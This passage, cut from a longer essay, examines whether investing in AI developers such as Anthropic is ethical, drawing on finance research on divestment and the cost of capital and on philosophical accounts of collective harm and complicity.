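| Index fund | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | 2.00 |
| AI shares, if nobody can sell them in time when progress is fast | $0 to donate | $0.50 | $0.35 | 0.35 |

The expected good from the AI shares is

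0.3 × 3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.05,

and from the index fund it is

0.3 × 1.25 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.25 × 1 = 2.00.

So the AI shares do about 50% more good than the index fund, even though their expected return is no higher. But nearly all of that good comes from the scenario in which progress is fast, and if the donor cannot sell in time, the shares do less than a fifth as much good as the fund. They are the better choice only if the chance of selling in time, given fast progress, is above about 61%. Selling in time was a serious problem for owners of private Anthropic shares. It is a much smaller problem for someone who buys on the Nasdaq, although that donor would still have to sell, find good projects and wait for results.

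Some donors think the financial case is stronger than this. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to half of it, their shares would do about ten times as well as the index. A donor who held only the index would then give up around 90% of the possible returns when the stakes were highest.

The example also depends on a dollar doing more good when progress is fast. If it does m times as much good as when progress is slow, the advantage of the AI shares is

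0.525 × (m − 1)

units per dollar invested. When m is 1 the two investments are equally good, and when m is below 1 the index fund is better.

The value of m might not be above 1. If progress were fast enough, there might be no time to train researchers or finish experiments. Many other donors would also get rich at the same time. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued this pledge at $37.8 billion before the IPO, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued it at $112 billion at the offer price. Much of that will go to other causes, but if even a tenth went to AI safety, an extra dollar would probably do less good than it would today. Kumar Garg, who advises donors on funding science, told KSL that spending charitable money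 well "is hard".

AI shares can also fall while the need for safety funding is rising. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if they crash, the budget for independent checks on AI will shrink just as the case for those checks gets stronger. A mission hedger instead expects shares to fall when progress slows and the danger recedes, and the hedge works as intended if the crash happens because models stop improving. But if an AI accident kills thousands of people and frightens investors, donors lose their money when they need it most.

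A donor who is very pessimistic about AI might instead hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. On this view, safety work can succeed only if something slows the industry down, so the money would be useful if that happened.

### Spreading ownership

Bostrom's proposal for worldwide share ownership, Open Global Investment, would leave the development of AGI to private companies under the laws of their home countries. A foreign government that owned part of the leading American developer, directly or through its citizens, would gain from that developer's success and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The scheme would use existing stock markets and company law, whereas governments would have to negotiate an international AI project from scratch.

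Buying shares to promote safety need not speed up AI. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper suggested that governments buy only existing shares on public markets, so that developers would receive no extra capital. But governments would also have less bargaining power if they gave developers no new money.

The proposal starts from the shares that founders and early backers already own, and new buyers tend to raise the value of those shares. Wei Dai therefore objected that the proposal would reward people for adding to the risk. Bostrom replied in part that governments could tax the largest fortunes, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP.

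Neither threshold would affect Anthropic's early backers. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, whereas Tallinn's stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price and each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, judging by their pledge. Bostrom gave these numbers only as an illustration, and a government could set much lower thresholds. But he said that tax rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with the proposal, so early backers would still keep a large reward.

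Others in the discussion suggested changing what insiders get in the first place. A developer could pay its first employees a fixed salary with no shares, or the largest owners could agree to give up some of their power under a contract that would take effect only if the others signed too. It is too late for Anthropic to do the first, and nobody has explained why the largest owners would agree to the second.

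Elon Musk of SpaceX has recommended that Anthropic give shares "directly to the public", according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Giving shares away would help people who can't afford them more than selling them would, though someone would have to decide who receives them.

It is also uncertain whether wider ownership would make AI safer. Foreign shareholders might worry less about an American developer getting ahead, but they would have a financial reason to oppose anything that slowed it down. If hundreds of millions of voters owned AI shares, a government that wanted a pause would have to ask them to accept a loss. Sharing the profits is a stronger argument for the proposal than reducing the risk.

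### Conflicts of interest

Suppose a charitable fund owns $1 billion of AI shares and is considering a $10 million grant to a campaign for an industry-wide pause. If the campaign succeeds, the shares will lose half their value. The fund's managers could easily feel that success would cost the fund $510 million, while it would cost a fund with no AI shares only the $10 million grant.

A perfectly consistent mission hedger would accept losing money in a pause, because the fund bought the shares to have more money if progress was fast, and a pause would mean it needed less. But people rarely accept losing half a billion dollars so easily, and charities have staff and grantees who depend on the money.

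Moving the shares into a charity, as Moskovitz did, removes the personal profit but not this temptation, since most philanthropists also want more to give away. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade on inside information or to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules stop employees from enriching themselves, but the organisation still has a reason to care how rich its donors are. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith nevertheless described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organisations likely to distribute the new AI wealth.

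The conflict can also affect groups that have never owned shares. The Cornell scholar Sarah Wolfolds told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to adjust their programmes "toward where the money is". Some critics expect donors enriched by Anthropic to fund technical research that lets AI development continue rather than campaigns to stop it. Much of the new money has not arrived yet, so it is too early to know whether they are right.

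### Silence and endorsement

Early investors may also have to keep quiet to be invited into later rounds, as one of Dai's defenders argued. Tallinn is a clear exception. He publicly backed the call for a pause in 2023, and in September 2026, with Anthropic's IPO approaching, he spent a week at the UN General Assembly warning that companies were racing to build a technology that "could end humanity". But Tallinn is a billionaire who had already invested, and a small venture firm hoping to join a developer's next round has much more to lose by speaking out.

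Tallinn's influence as an investor is harder to see. According to CzechCrunch, he has said that he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who shared his concerns. Private conversations may have changed decisions that outsiders never heard about, but Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, which was the most visible thing Tallinn wanted from the company.

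A well-known investor can also make a company look safer than it is. The Ford Foundation's name was probably worth more to Anthropic than its part of the $5 million. The foundations used their Observer article to praise the company's safety record and encourage others to invest. Dai refused to invest partly to avoid giving this kind of approval, and Tallinn has said the same worry made him hesitate.

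In the online discussion, someone suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers thinking of working there would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold executives to account. This seems an easy and sensible precaution. It would also have helped the foundations, because a respected investor who has publicly set conditions can embarrass a company by selling their shares when it breaks those conditions.

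### Whether later grants can make up for earlier harm

People who fly sometimes pay to have as much carbon dioxide taken out of the air as their flight puts in. This is a form of moral offsetting, which means making up for a harm by doing at least as much good. If the removal is real and happens soon, nobody ends up worse off. A factory owner who poisons one village and builds a clinic in another is much harder to defend, because the poisoned villagers get nothing.

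Safety grants could resemble either case. If an investment slightly raises the chance of human extinction and the grants it pays for lower that chance by more, everyone alive is safer, including those who never agreed to the risk. But if criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital, a grant that prevents a different attack does nothing for the patients. The UN principles' rule against offsetting concerns good done elsewhere, so it doesn't quite cover a grant that reduces the same risk the investor helped create. Even so, such a grant would not make up for the harm to the patients.

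Suppose a founding investment raises the chance of extinction by 2 in a million. The profits could later lower it by 5 in a million, but there is only a 50% chance that the money arrives in time and funds safety work that succeeds. The expected reduction is 2.5 in a million, so the plan lowers the risk by a net 0.5 in a million, which is about 4,000 expected lives saved in a world of 8 billion people. If the chance of success is 40%, the plan has no net effect on the risk, and if it is 30%, the plan adds about 4,000 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to say which case describes Anthropic's first investors.

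Only grants that depend on an investment should count toward offsetting its harm. Moskovitz and Tuna were funding AI safety work with their Facebook fortune years before Anthropic existed, so those grants cannot offset any harm their Anthropic investment did. The extra grants they make with its proceeds would count, and so would Tallinn's.

Unlike carbon offsets, safety grants can come too late, because they are useless after an extinction. An investor who relies on future grants to justify a stake therefore has a strong reason to sell early and give quickly, even if the shares are still rising. The investor also has reason to make the commitment binding, because people often change their plans for money once they have it. Moskovitz's stake already belongs to a nonprofit, while the use of Tallinn's still depends on what he decides when he is free to sell.

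## Whether an investor's money changes what a developer does

Buying a developer's shares makes the world safer or more dangerous only if it changes what the developer does. People who worry about such purchases usually think that they raise the share price, which lowers the developer's cost of capital (the return it has to offer investors). The developer can then spend more on computing power and staff, which makes its models more capable and so changes the risk to everyone. In the primary market, the buyer also gives the developer money directly.

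The expected harm from an investment is then a product of four factors:

expected harm = I × a × g × h

An investor puts in a sum I. The additionality, a, is the fraction of that sum the developer would not have had without this investor. Each additional dollar buys an amount g of progress in AI, and each unit of progress causes an expected harm h.

Investors know *I* to the dollar. Economists have studied *a* for decades, mostly in other industries, and their estimates range from almost nothing to a sizeable fraction. Outsiders can only guess at *g*, with some help from developers' accounts. People disagree even about whether *h* is positive or negative, since progress at a careful developer might take business from a reckless one.

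In the earlier pro rata example, someone who bought $81,300 of shares in Anthropic's IPO was responsible for 80 expected deaths. That calculation set a to 1, which assumes Anthropic would have raised $81,300 less without that buyer, and set g × h to about one expected death per $1,000.

### What happens when investors refuse

Most of the evidence on whether an investor's money changes what a company does comes from divestment, because economists can observe what happens to companies that many investors avoid. If refusing to hold a share lowers its price, buying it should raise the price by a similar amount.

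When some investors avoid polluters, the rest have to hold more of the polluters' shares than a well-diversified portfolio would contain. They accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter cleans up once that increase costs more than cleaning up would. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models this process. With realistic numbers, no polluter reformed until green investors controlled more than 20% of all funds, and the evidence at the time suggested that they controlled 10% at most.

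The threshold for AI might be higher. A factory can fit a filter and keep making the same product, but a developer that stopped training more capable models would give up most of what its investors are paying for.

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied US companies that sell alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Institutions owned about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Between 1965 and 2006, the "sin" shares returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable shares. Investors also valued the "sin" companies 15% to 20% lower, which implies a cost of capital about 2 percentage points a year higher.

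Some of that gap probably compensates investors for the risk of lawsuits, and tobacco companies may have had better luck in court than investors expected. But without tobacco, the extra return was about 2.5% a year. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, repeated the test with newer data and contrasted their result with the many stock market patterns that weaken once researchers publish them.

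This is the best evidence that investors can make an industry's capital noticeably more expensive by avoiding it for decades. It is much weaker evidence that avoidance changes what companies do, since the tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes throughout. Hong and Kacperczyk also describe an earlier study that found the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little effect on the value of companies operating there.

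Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They used a standard model of share prices, in which investors care only about risk and return, and added a group who refuse to hold "dirty" companies. The refusal raises the dirty companies' cost of capital by approximately

MRP × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²),

where MRP is the extra return that shares in general pay over safe assets, V is the dirty companies' fraction of the market, γ is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold them, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares. If ρ is close to 1, the two kinds of share are nearly interchangeable, and other investors need hardly any discount to swap one for the other.

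Their main estimate used a market risk premium of 6%, a V of 27%, a γ of 2% and a ρ of 0.93, and the cost of capital rose by 0.44 basis points. Even with γ at 33%, the highest figure they could find from the industry's own trade groups, it rose by only 10.6 basis points.

They then checked the model against real prices, using changes between 2002 and 2021 in an index of companies that meet social and environmental standards. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that 86% of investors would have to divest to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

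The formula might give a larger result for AI developers, because they make up a large part of the stock market and their shares may move less closely with the rest of it. If they were 20% of the market with a correlation of 0.8, and 5% of investors refused to hold their shares, their cost of capital would rise by about 2.3 basis points, which is five times the main estimate but still tiny.

### Why the estimates disagree

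The model behind these small numbers assumes that other investors readily buy when someone sells. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that many can't. A fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares cannot sell them all when they become expensive, and an index fund doesn't trade in response to prices.

When investors moved $1 from bonds into shares, the value of the whole stock market rose by about $5, with estimates between $3 and $8. Standard theory predicts an effect about a hundred times smaller. The estimates come from how prices responded to changes in large institutions' holdings that seemed specific to one institution or sector.

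The $5 estimate does not apply to someone who sells Microsoft shares to buy Anthropic's, because no money enters the market as a whole. For a single company, each $1 invested adds about $1 of market value, according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), a commentary on Gabaix and Koijen's work. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (Chaudhry, 2026), a set of discussion slides, puts the increase at about $2, so buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%.

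Chaudhry was responding to van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), who argue that estimates like these can be wrong by orders of magnitude. In theory, the elasticity of demand for a single company's shares (the percentage fall in holdings for each 1% rise in price) should be more than 5,000, but measured elasticities are close to 1 or lower. Van Binsbergen and colleagues think the measurements fail because investors can resell. If a share's price jumps 1% and everyone expects it to stay there for a year, nobody has a reason to sell today, so investors look unresponsive when they are not. If price shifts last two years on average and investors can trade daily, the usual method would find only 1/730 of the true elasticity.

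Chaudhry replied with an analogy. If a shop cuts the price of cereal by 10% for one day, customers stock up, but if the cut is permanent, they buy only a little more. Which response to measure depends on the question. Estimating the effect of a lasting change in demand requires the response to a lasting change in price.

This matters for ethical investors because someone who refuses on principle to own AI companies normally intends to keep refusing. Van Binsbergen and colleagues themselves show that a permanent purchase could plausibly raise the value of the whole market by about twice the amount spent, even if investors trade freely. So I think their criticism supports the claim "my purchase cannot move the price" less than it first seems to.

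The remaining disagreement is large. If the owners of 5% of a developer's shares sold for good, Chaudhry's figure implies that the price would fall by about 10%. Dividing that fall by the shares' duration (roughly, the average number of years investors wait for their money) gives the rise in the cost of capital. For a duration of 20 years, the rise would be 50 basis points, about twenty times what Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gave for a similar refusal to hold shares.

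Some of the other differences come from who refuses to invest and for how long. Hong and Kacperczyk studied four decades in which pension funds and universities avoided three small industries. Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate is for 2% of investors avoiding more than a quarter of the market.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a more favourable view of divestment than most economists. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argued that the first dollar divested is extremely effective because it costs the investor almost nothing. An investor who already has the best mix of shares loses very little by selling a small amount of one of them, and the loss grows with the square of the amount sold. If selling a whole holding makes the portfolio worse by the equivalent of $8 a year, selling half of it costs $2.

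A critic quoted Christiano's estimate that an investor could give up less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5. At that rate, cutting Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion by 1% would cost divesting investors about $34 million. The critic thought this unrealistic because, if it were true, companies would routinely cripple their competitors by betting against their shares. The ratio also gets worse with each additional dollar, so Christiano's estimate supports small reductions in holdings by many people more than complete divestment by a few.

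### What a higher cost of capital would do to Anthropic

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The table shows how much various increases in the cost of capital would add to Anthropic's annual costs if it had to raise the whole sum from investors at once. It will not have to, so the figures are upper limits.

| Estimate | Rise in cost of capital | Added cost per year |
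|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main estimate | 0.44 basis points | $35 million |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, a third of investors refuse | 10.6 basis points | $850 million |
| Hong and Kacperczyk, sin companies | about 2 percentage points | $16 billion |

An extra cost of $35 million a year would barely affect Anthropic, which takes in that much in about five hours at its third-quarter rate of sales. A cost of $16 billion a year would be nearly a quarter of its revenue and would force it to cancel or delay some of its plans.

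### When expensive capital makes a company worse

A higher cost of capital does not necessarily make a company behave better. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, examined how companies' greenhouse gas emissions change when financing becomes cheaper or more expensive. They ranked companies by emissions per dollar of revenue, and by that measure the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest fifth. When financing became harder for the dirtiest companies, for instance after a bad year for their industry, they became dirtier. The cleanest companies barely changed, whether financing became easier or harder.

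Their explanation is that expensive capital makes managers favour quick profits. Running an old plant harder brings in cash now, while building a cleaner one costs money upfront and pays off slowly. Investors who avoid the dirtiest companies may therefore remove the money that would have paid for improvements.

In the current version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) write more cautiously that such strategies "contain a counterproductive channel". The finding also concerns emissions per unit of output. A large enough increase in the cost of capital would still drive dirty companies out of business and end their emissions.

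Nobody knows whether the same thing would happen at an AI developer. A developer short of money might cut safety research, which brings in little revenue, and release models before testing them properly. But training a more capable model is also a large expense that pays off later, so the developer might cut that too. The loss of safety research and testing should worry anyone who wants developers to be more careful, though someone who wants less AI development altogether could accept it if it came with less training of more capable models.

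Divestment can also enrich people who do not share the investor's concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* describes how buyers with no moral objection get the shares cheaply and earn higher returns. As they grow richer, they buy more, which shrinks the discount over time. If the extra return were Hong and Kacperczyk's 2% a year, such a buyer would have about 80% more money after 30 years than someone who earned the ordinary return.

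### A first round with few backers

Early investors are the hardest to replace, because a start-up may have only a few people willing to fund it and no stock exchange on which to find others. Max Carpendale reviewed divestment for a group that advises animal charities. He found that it affected listed companies' share prices in the short term but not the long term, and he expected stronger effects in less efficient markets such as angel investing, where individuals back new companies.

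Tallinn believes Anthropic would have raised the money without him, perhaps even at a higher valuation. He points out that venture firms funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. One critic had argued that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. After hearing Tallinn's reply, the critic accepted that venture firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway.

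So the two sides no longer disagree much about the money, but a small chance that a founding investment was necessary can matter more than a large sum later. Suppose a backer puts $60 million into a start-up that, if it succeeds, will raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. There is a 98% chance that someone else would have invested instead, and a 2% chance that the company would never have existed. The backer therefore adds 2% of those expected deaths, or 1.6 million, which is one for every $37.50 invested.

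If the company makes the world safer by one percentage point, the same backer saves an expected 1.6 million lives. Early investors therefore have the strongest reason to find out whether the company is more likely to make the world safer or more dangerous, though they have the least information to judge by.

An investor is easier to replace once a company is established. About a year after the first round, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. That was far more than any of the first backers had invested, but Tallinn says the company was already well under way by then.

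### An oversubscribed IPO

Buyers asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its IPO. If one had withdrawn, the banks could have sold those shares to someone else at the same price, $83. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, but one buyer was still easy to replace.

However, the orders also helped to set the price. Strong demand let Anthropic charge more than its initial range, so each order may have contributed a little to what it raised. Let M be the percentage by which a share price rises when someone buys 1% of the company. If V is the value of the company and S is the value of the new shares it sells, an investment of I raises the price by a fraction M × I / V, and the company's proceeds by M × I × S / V. Dividing by I gives the additionality:

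a = M × S / V

Anthropic sold $91.6 billion of new shares at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, so S / V was about 8%. The result then depends almost entirely on M.

| Assumption about prices | M | Additionality | Expected deaths for the $81,300 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other investors respond as in standard theory | 1/5,000 | 0.002% | 0.001 |
| *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* | 1 | 8% | 7 |
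| Chaudhry | 2 | 17% | 13 |

The last two rows are probably too high for this IPO. Economists estimated M from trading on stock exchanges, where prices adjust until supply meets demand. Anthropic's banks instead set a price of $83, at which most orders went unfilled. The first trade was at $111.50, which suggests that somewhat weaker demand would not have changed the banks' price.

OpenAI's unfinished private round is closer to the opposite case. In mid-November it was about $5 billion short of even its reduced target, so a new investor with $1 billion might well provide money that OpenAI would not otherwise get. How much an investor adds to a developer's funding can therefore differ greatly between two developers in the same month.

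### Trading in a company with plenty of cash

Buying Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq today can help Anthropic only through the share price. A higher price lets a company raise more from each new share, pay staff with fewer shares and buy other companies more cheaply.

If Anthropic issues new shares worth 2% of the company each year and Chaudhry's estimate is right, buying and holding $81,300 of its shares would be worth about $3,250 a year to Anthropic, compared with 33 cents on the standard theory. If prices respond as strongly as Chaudhry believes, buying from another shareholder could, after a few years, matter nearly as much as buying in the IPO did.

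Index funds will buy Anthropic shares on December 21, but the price change that day will not settle whether their demand raises the share price. Traders have known about the purchases for some time and may already have bought shares to sell to the funds, so the price could stay the same that day even if the demand had raised it earlier.

Extra money also has to change what Anthropic does. Its cash at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the IPO and the private placement, comes to about $249 billion before fees. It already had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic could therefore lose a few million dollars without cancelling anything.

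Anthropic's commitments, however, suggest that it may need more money. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, counted about $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic's $249 billion would cover a little over half of the $450 billion, or less than a third of Mowshowitz's $800 billion, and he expects Anthropic to need still more computing power. Investors' money may therefore have its main effect years from now, when Anthropic decides how many new agreements it can afford.

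Even then, Anthropic could borrow. Its riskier debt trades at an interest rate of about 8.5%, so replacing $1,000 that an investor withheld would cost it about $85 a year. By this reasoning, the investor contributes the interest saved, not the full $1,000, at least while lenders are willing to lend.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with profits from their other businesses, so someone who buys their shares for the first time probably affects AI development even less than someone who buys Anthropic's.

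### Why the buyer's figure is not zero

Suppose 1% of the buyer's $81,300 was additional, a percentage between the extremes in the table. Anthropic then ended up with $813 more because of this buyer, and the estimate of 80 expected deaths falls to 0.8.

The banks had so many other buyers that the order probably made no difference, but its effect can still average 1% if it made a large difference in a few possible cases. Suppose the banks set the price in whole dollars and would have charged $1 less for every 1.3 billion shares missing from the orders. The buyer's 980 shares then had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of raising the price from $82 to $83. The extra dollar per share was worth about $1.1 billion to Anthropic, so the order added roughly $830 on average, or 1% of what the buyer paid.

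The figure would be exactly zero only if the banks were certain to find another buyer on identical terms. Our buyer's purchase also leaves that other buyer's money free for something else. If the money goes into OpenAI's next round, the purchase has slightly helped a competitor of Anthropic. If it goes into a supermarket chain, the purchase has unintentionally moved a little money away from AI.

An expected 0.8 deaths would be a terrible harm to cause for a profit of a few thousand dollars. But the figure still depends on the invented percentage point of extra risk and on the assumption that every dollar did equal harm. Accounting for additionality greatly reduces the estimate, but most of the uncertainty remains in g and h, which finance research does not measure.

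### What a backer's name is worth

Investors can affect a developer without changing how much money it has. Tallinn finds it plausible that Anthropic's early backers helped it recruit, but he is unsure. His critics think the backers' support mattered more. One argued that Anthropic might have lost much of its base if the wider community of people worried about AI had declined to support it, although that community would then have lost its influence over the company and any profits.

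Neither side cites evidence from the people Anthropic hired about whether the list of investors affected their decision to join. Even if it did, the effect on safety depends on what they would have done instead. A researcher who would otherwise have worked at OpenAI adds little to the total effort to build advanced AI by joining Anthropic, while one who would have stayed at a university adds much more.

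Tallinn's account also gives reason to think that his money was not fully replaceable. He believes Anthropic's founders did not want venture firms' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy. If so, venture money might have produced a company of the same size that behaved differently. Tallinn's investment would then have mattered more than he usually claims, and possibly for the better, if patient backers gave the founders more freedom to be careful.

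Refusing to invest can also send a signal. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* leaves stigma out of its model but accepts that social pressure on managers can be as effective as financial pressure. A famous investor who publicly turned down a developer might make engineers hesitate to join it or encourage legislators to look at it more closely. Quiet refusals by funds probably do much less. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds pick companies with better records on pollution and workplace safety, but do not significantly change how those companies behave.

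A saver with ten shares has no such influence. A founding backer known for worrying about AI may have had more effect, good or bad, by being named as an investor than by providing money.

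## Whether an investor who changes nothing can still be responsible

The usual defence of someone who invests in a dangerous company is that somebody else would have bought the shares. This clears the investor of blame only if people can't be responsible for harm that would have happened without them. The claim that somebody else would have bought the shares is close to true for most buyers in Anthropic's IPO, since the banks had orders for nearly seven times as many shares as they were selling.

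People's intuitions about this differ. In an online discussion, one investor described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The investor did not expect the sale to change the course of AI, but wrote, "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity." One person replied that owning the shares had a negligible effect on the companies. Another compared this argument to saying it is fine to vote for Hitler because one vote will not decide the election.

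### Acts that do harm only together

The best-known attack on the defence is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, because the man would have died anyway. Parfit finds it absurd to infer that neither did anything wrong. He concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

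Parfit applies the same idea to tiny effects. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current through a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause severe pain. He holds that each torturer acts wrongly, because together they make people suffer, the victims suffer most if all the torturers act, and each torturer knows this and expects enough of the others to act too.

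Buyers in Anthropic's IPO were like the torturers in two ways. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and they could expect many other people to buy. But the torturers certainly hurt their victims, while people dispute whether investors' money makes the world more dangerous. Anthropic also had more buyers than it needed, so most of the extra orders could only help push up the price.

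Parfit has to explain who belongs to a harmful group, because otherwise it could include anyone. The man would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This identifies the two gunmen, but no particular investors in the IPO. Investors ordered close to 6.9 billion shares and 980 million were on sale, so shares would have gone unsold only if investors who ordered roughly 5.9 billion of them had stayed away, and countless combinations of investors had orders adding up to that many.

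Parfit noticed this problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners, though four would be enough. Any two could have prevented the rescue by leaving, so there is no single smallest group, yet the five clearly save the miners together. He suggests looking at what people know. Someone who knows a group doing good is already big enough has no reason to join it. But that rule is about benefits, and it would hardly excuse a third gunman who fired because he could see two others firing.

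If investors together do harm, Parfit's view does little to excuse them. But he also rejects the pro rata method by which the buyer of $81,300 of shares was held responsible for 80 expected deaths. Suppose four people on the platform can save a hundred miners without help, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If everyone on the platform takes an equal share of the credit, the fifth person is credited with saving 20 lives for joining and only 10 for going elsewhere. But joining saves nobody extra, and the ten people elsewhere die. In the same way, the buyer may belong to a group that does harm without being responsible for any fixed fraction of it.

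### Small chances and large buffers

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to answer the defence without appealing to groups. He is a consequentialist, which means he thinks that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens suffer on factory farms. But a customer who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference, and in that case 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm from buying one chicken is therefore

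(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering.

The size of the crate does not matter, because a larger crate makes the difference less likely but more serious.

If selling shares worked like this, an investor who supplied a millionth of the money would on average cause a millionth of the harm. Kagan agrees with Parfit that people should not simply divide up the blame, but his reasoning would restore the figure of 80 expected deaths as an estimate of the purchase's actual effect.

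Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know too much for this reasoning to work. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows Richard's sales also knows that buying one more T-shirt has almost no chance of leading him to print more. Supply chains contain many similar buffers, such as meat that goes out of date on the shelf. Budolfson argues that even small, reliable buffers make the expected effect of one purchase far smaller than the average effect.

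Anthropic has very large buffers. Suppose it would have cancelled a $10 billion computing contract if its IPO had raised less than $60 billion. The IPO raised more than $90 billion, and the banks could see from the orders that it would not come near $60 billion, so our buyer had practically no chance of deciding whether the contract went ahead. Kagan's reasoning would put that chance at about 1 in 123,000. Share prices can move by a cent, which makes them more sensitive than Richard's printing, but a slightly lower price need not change anything Anthropic does.

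Kagan accepts that knowledge can excuse someone. If a customer knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chickens that day, buying the 67th would do no harm, and Kagan would not object to it. An investor who had seen the banks' order book could use the same excuse.

Budolfson points out a strange result of judging purchases only by their effects. On that view, factory farmers could make their customers blameless by wasting more meat, so that no single purchase affected the number of animals they raised. By the same reasoning, a developer could make its investors blameless by raising far more money than it needed, which is hard to believe.

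He also thinks buffers cast doubt on the charge of complicity. If buying one chicken does not increase a farm's revenue, it is unclear how the customer has supported the farm. An IPO buyer could similarly argue that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without them. But Anthropic still received their money, and some philosophers think a person can contribute to an outcome without changing it.

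### Helping without making a difference

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) thinks an act can be useful even if it makes no difference, though people often assume otherwise. For example, many people vote to help their candidate get elected, without ever thinking that one vote might decide the election. Nefsky thinks they are right that their votes help.

On her account, someone's act can help to bring about an outcome if, when they act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way, and might still happen partly because enough people do. If the outcome is already settled, one more act is superfluous.

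OpenAI's unfinished private round fits this description well, because a new investor could still help it succeed. Once the banks had more orders than shares, the success of Anthropic's IPO was no longer in doubt, so another buyer could not help it succeed. Nefsky's account therefore seems to excuse most buyers in the IPO.

But the answer changes if we ask instead whether developers will find enough capital over the next ten years to build something catastrophic. That is still an open question, and anyone who gives them new money might be helping. It is hard to say which of these outcomes an investor should consider. The reason to refuse also gets weaker as the outcome becomes more certain and as each person's contribution gets smaller, so on Nefsky's account a small investor's reason to refuse may be easy to outweigh.

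Nefsky describes the duty in such cases as imperfect, meaning that people must do the right thing often enough over time but need not do it on every occasion. Someone who cares about climate change should choose often enough not to drive or fly, but one drive on a sunny Sunday need not be wrong. An investor could have a similar duty not to make a habit of funding dangerous companies. A venture firm that backed one reckless developer after another would fail to meet that duty, but a saver whose pension fund holds a little Anthropic stock could probably meet it without changing funds.

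### Joining a project or trading a claim

So far the question has been what investors' money does, alone or together. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) puts much more weight on what people intend. One of his opening examples is owning stock in a company that does business in a country that jails political dissenters.

If one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, both can say "we had a picnic", because each did their part with the picnic in mind. Kutz thinks that wrongs can work the same way. People who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for the harm it causes, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes this principle and discusses two of Kutz's examples:

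- An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz says that continuing to work with it is enough for complicity.
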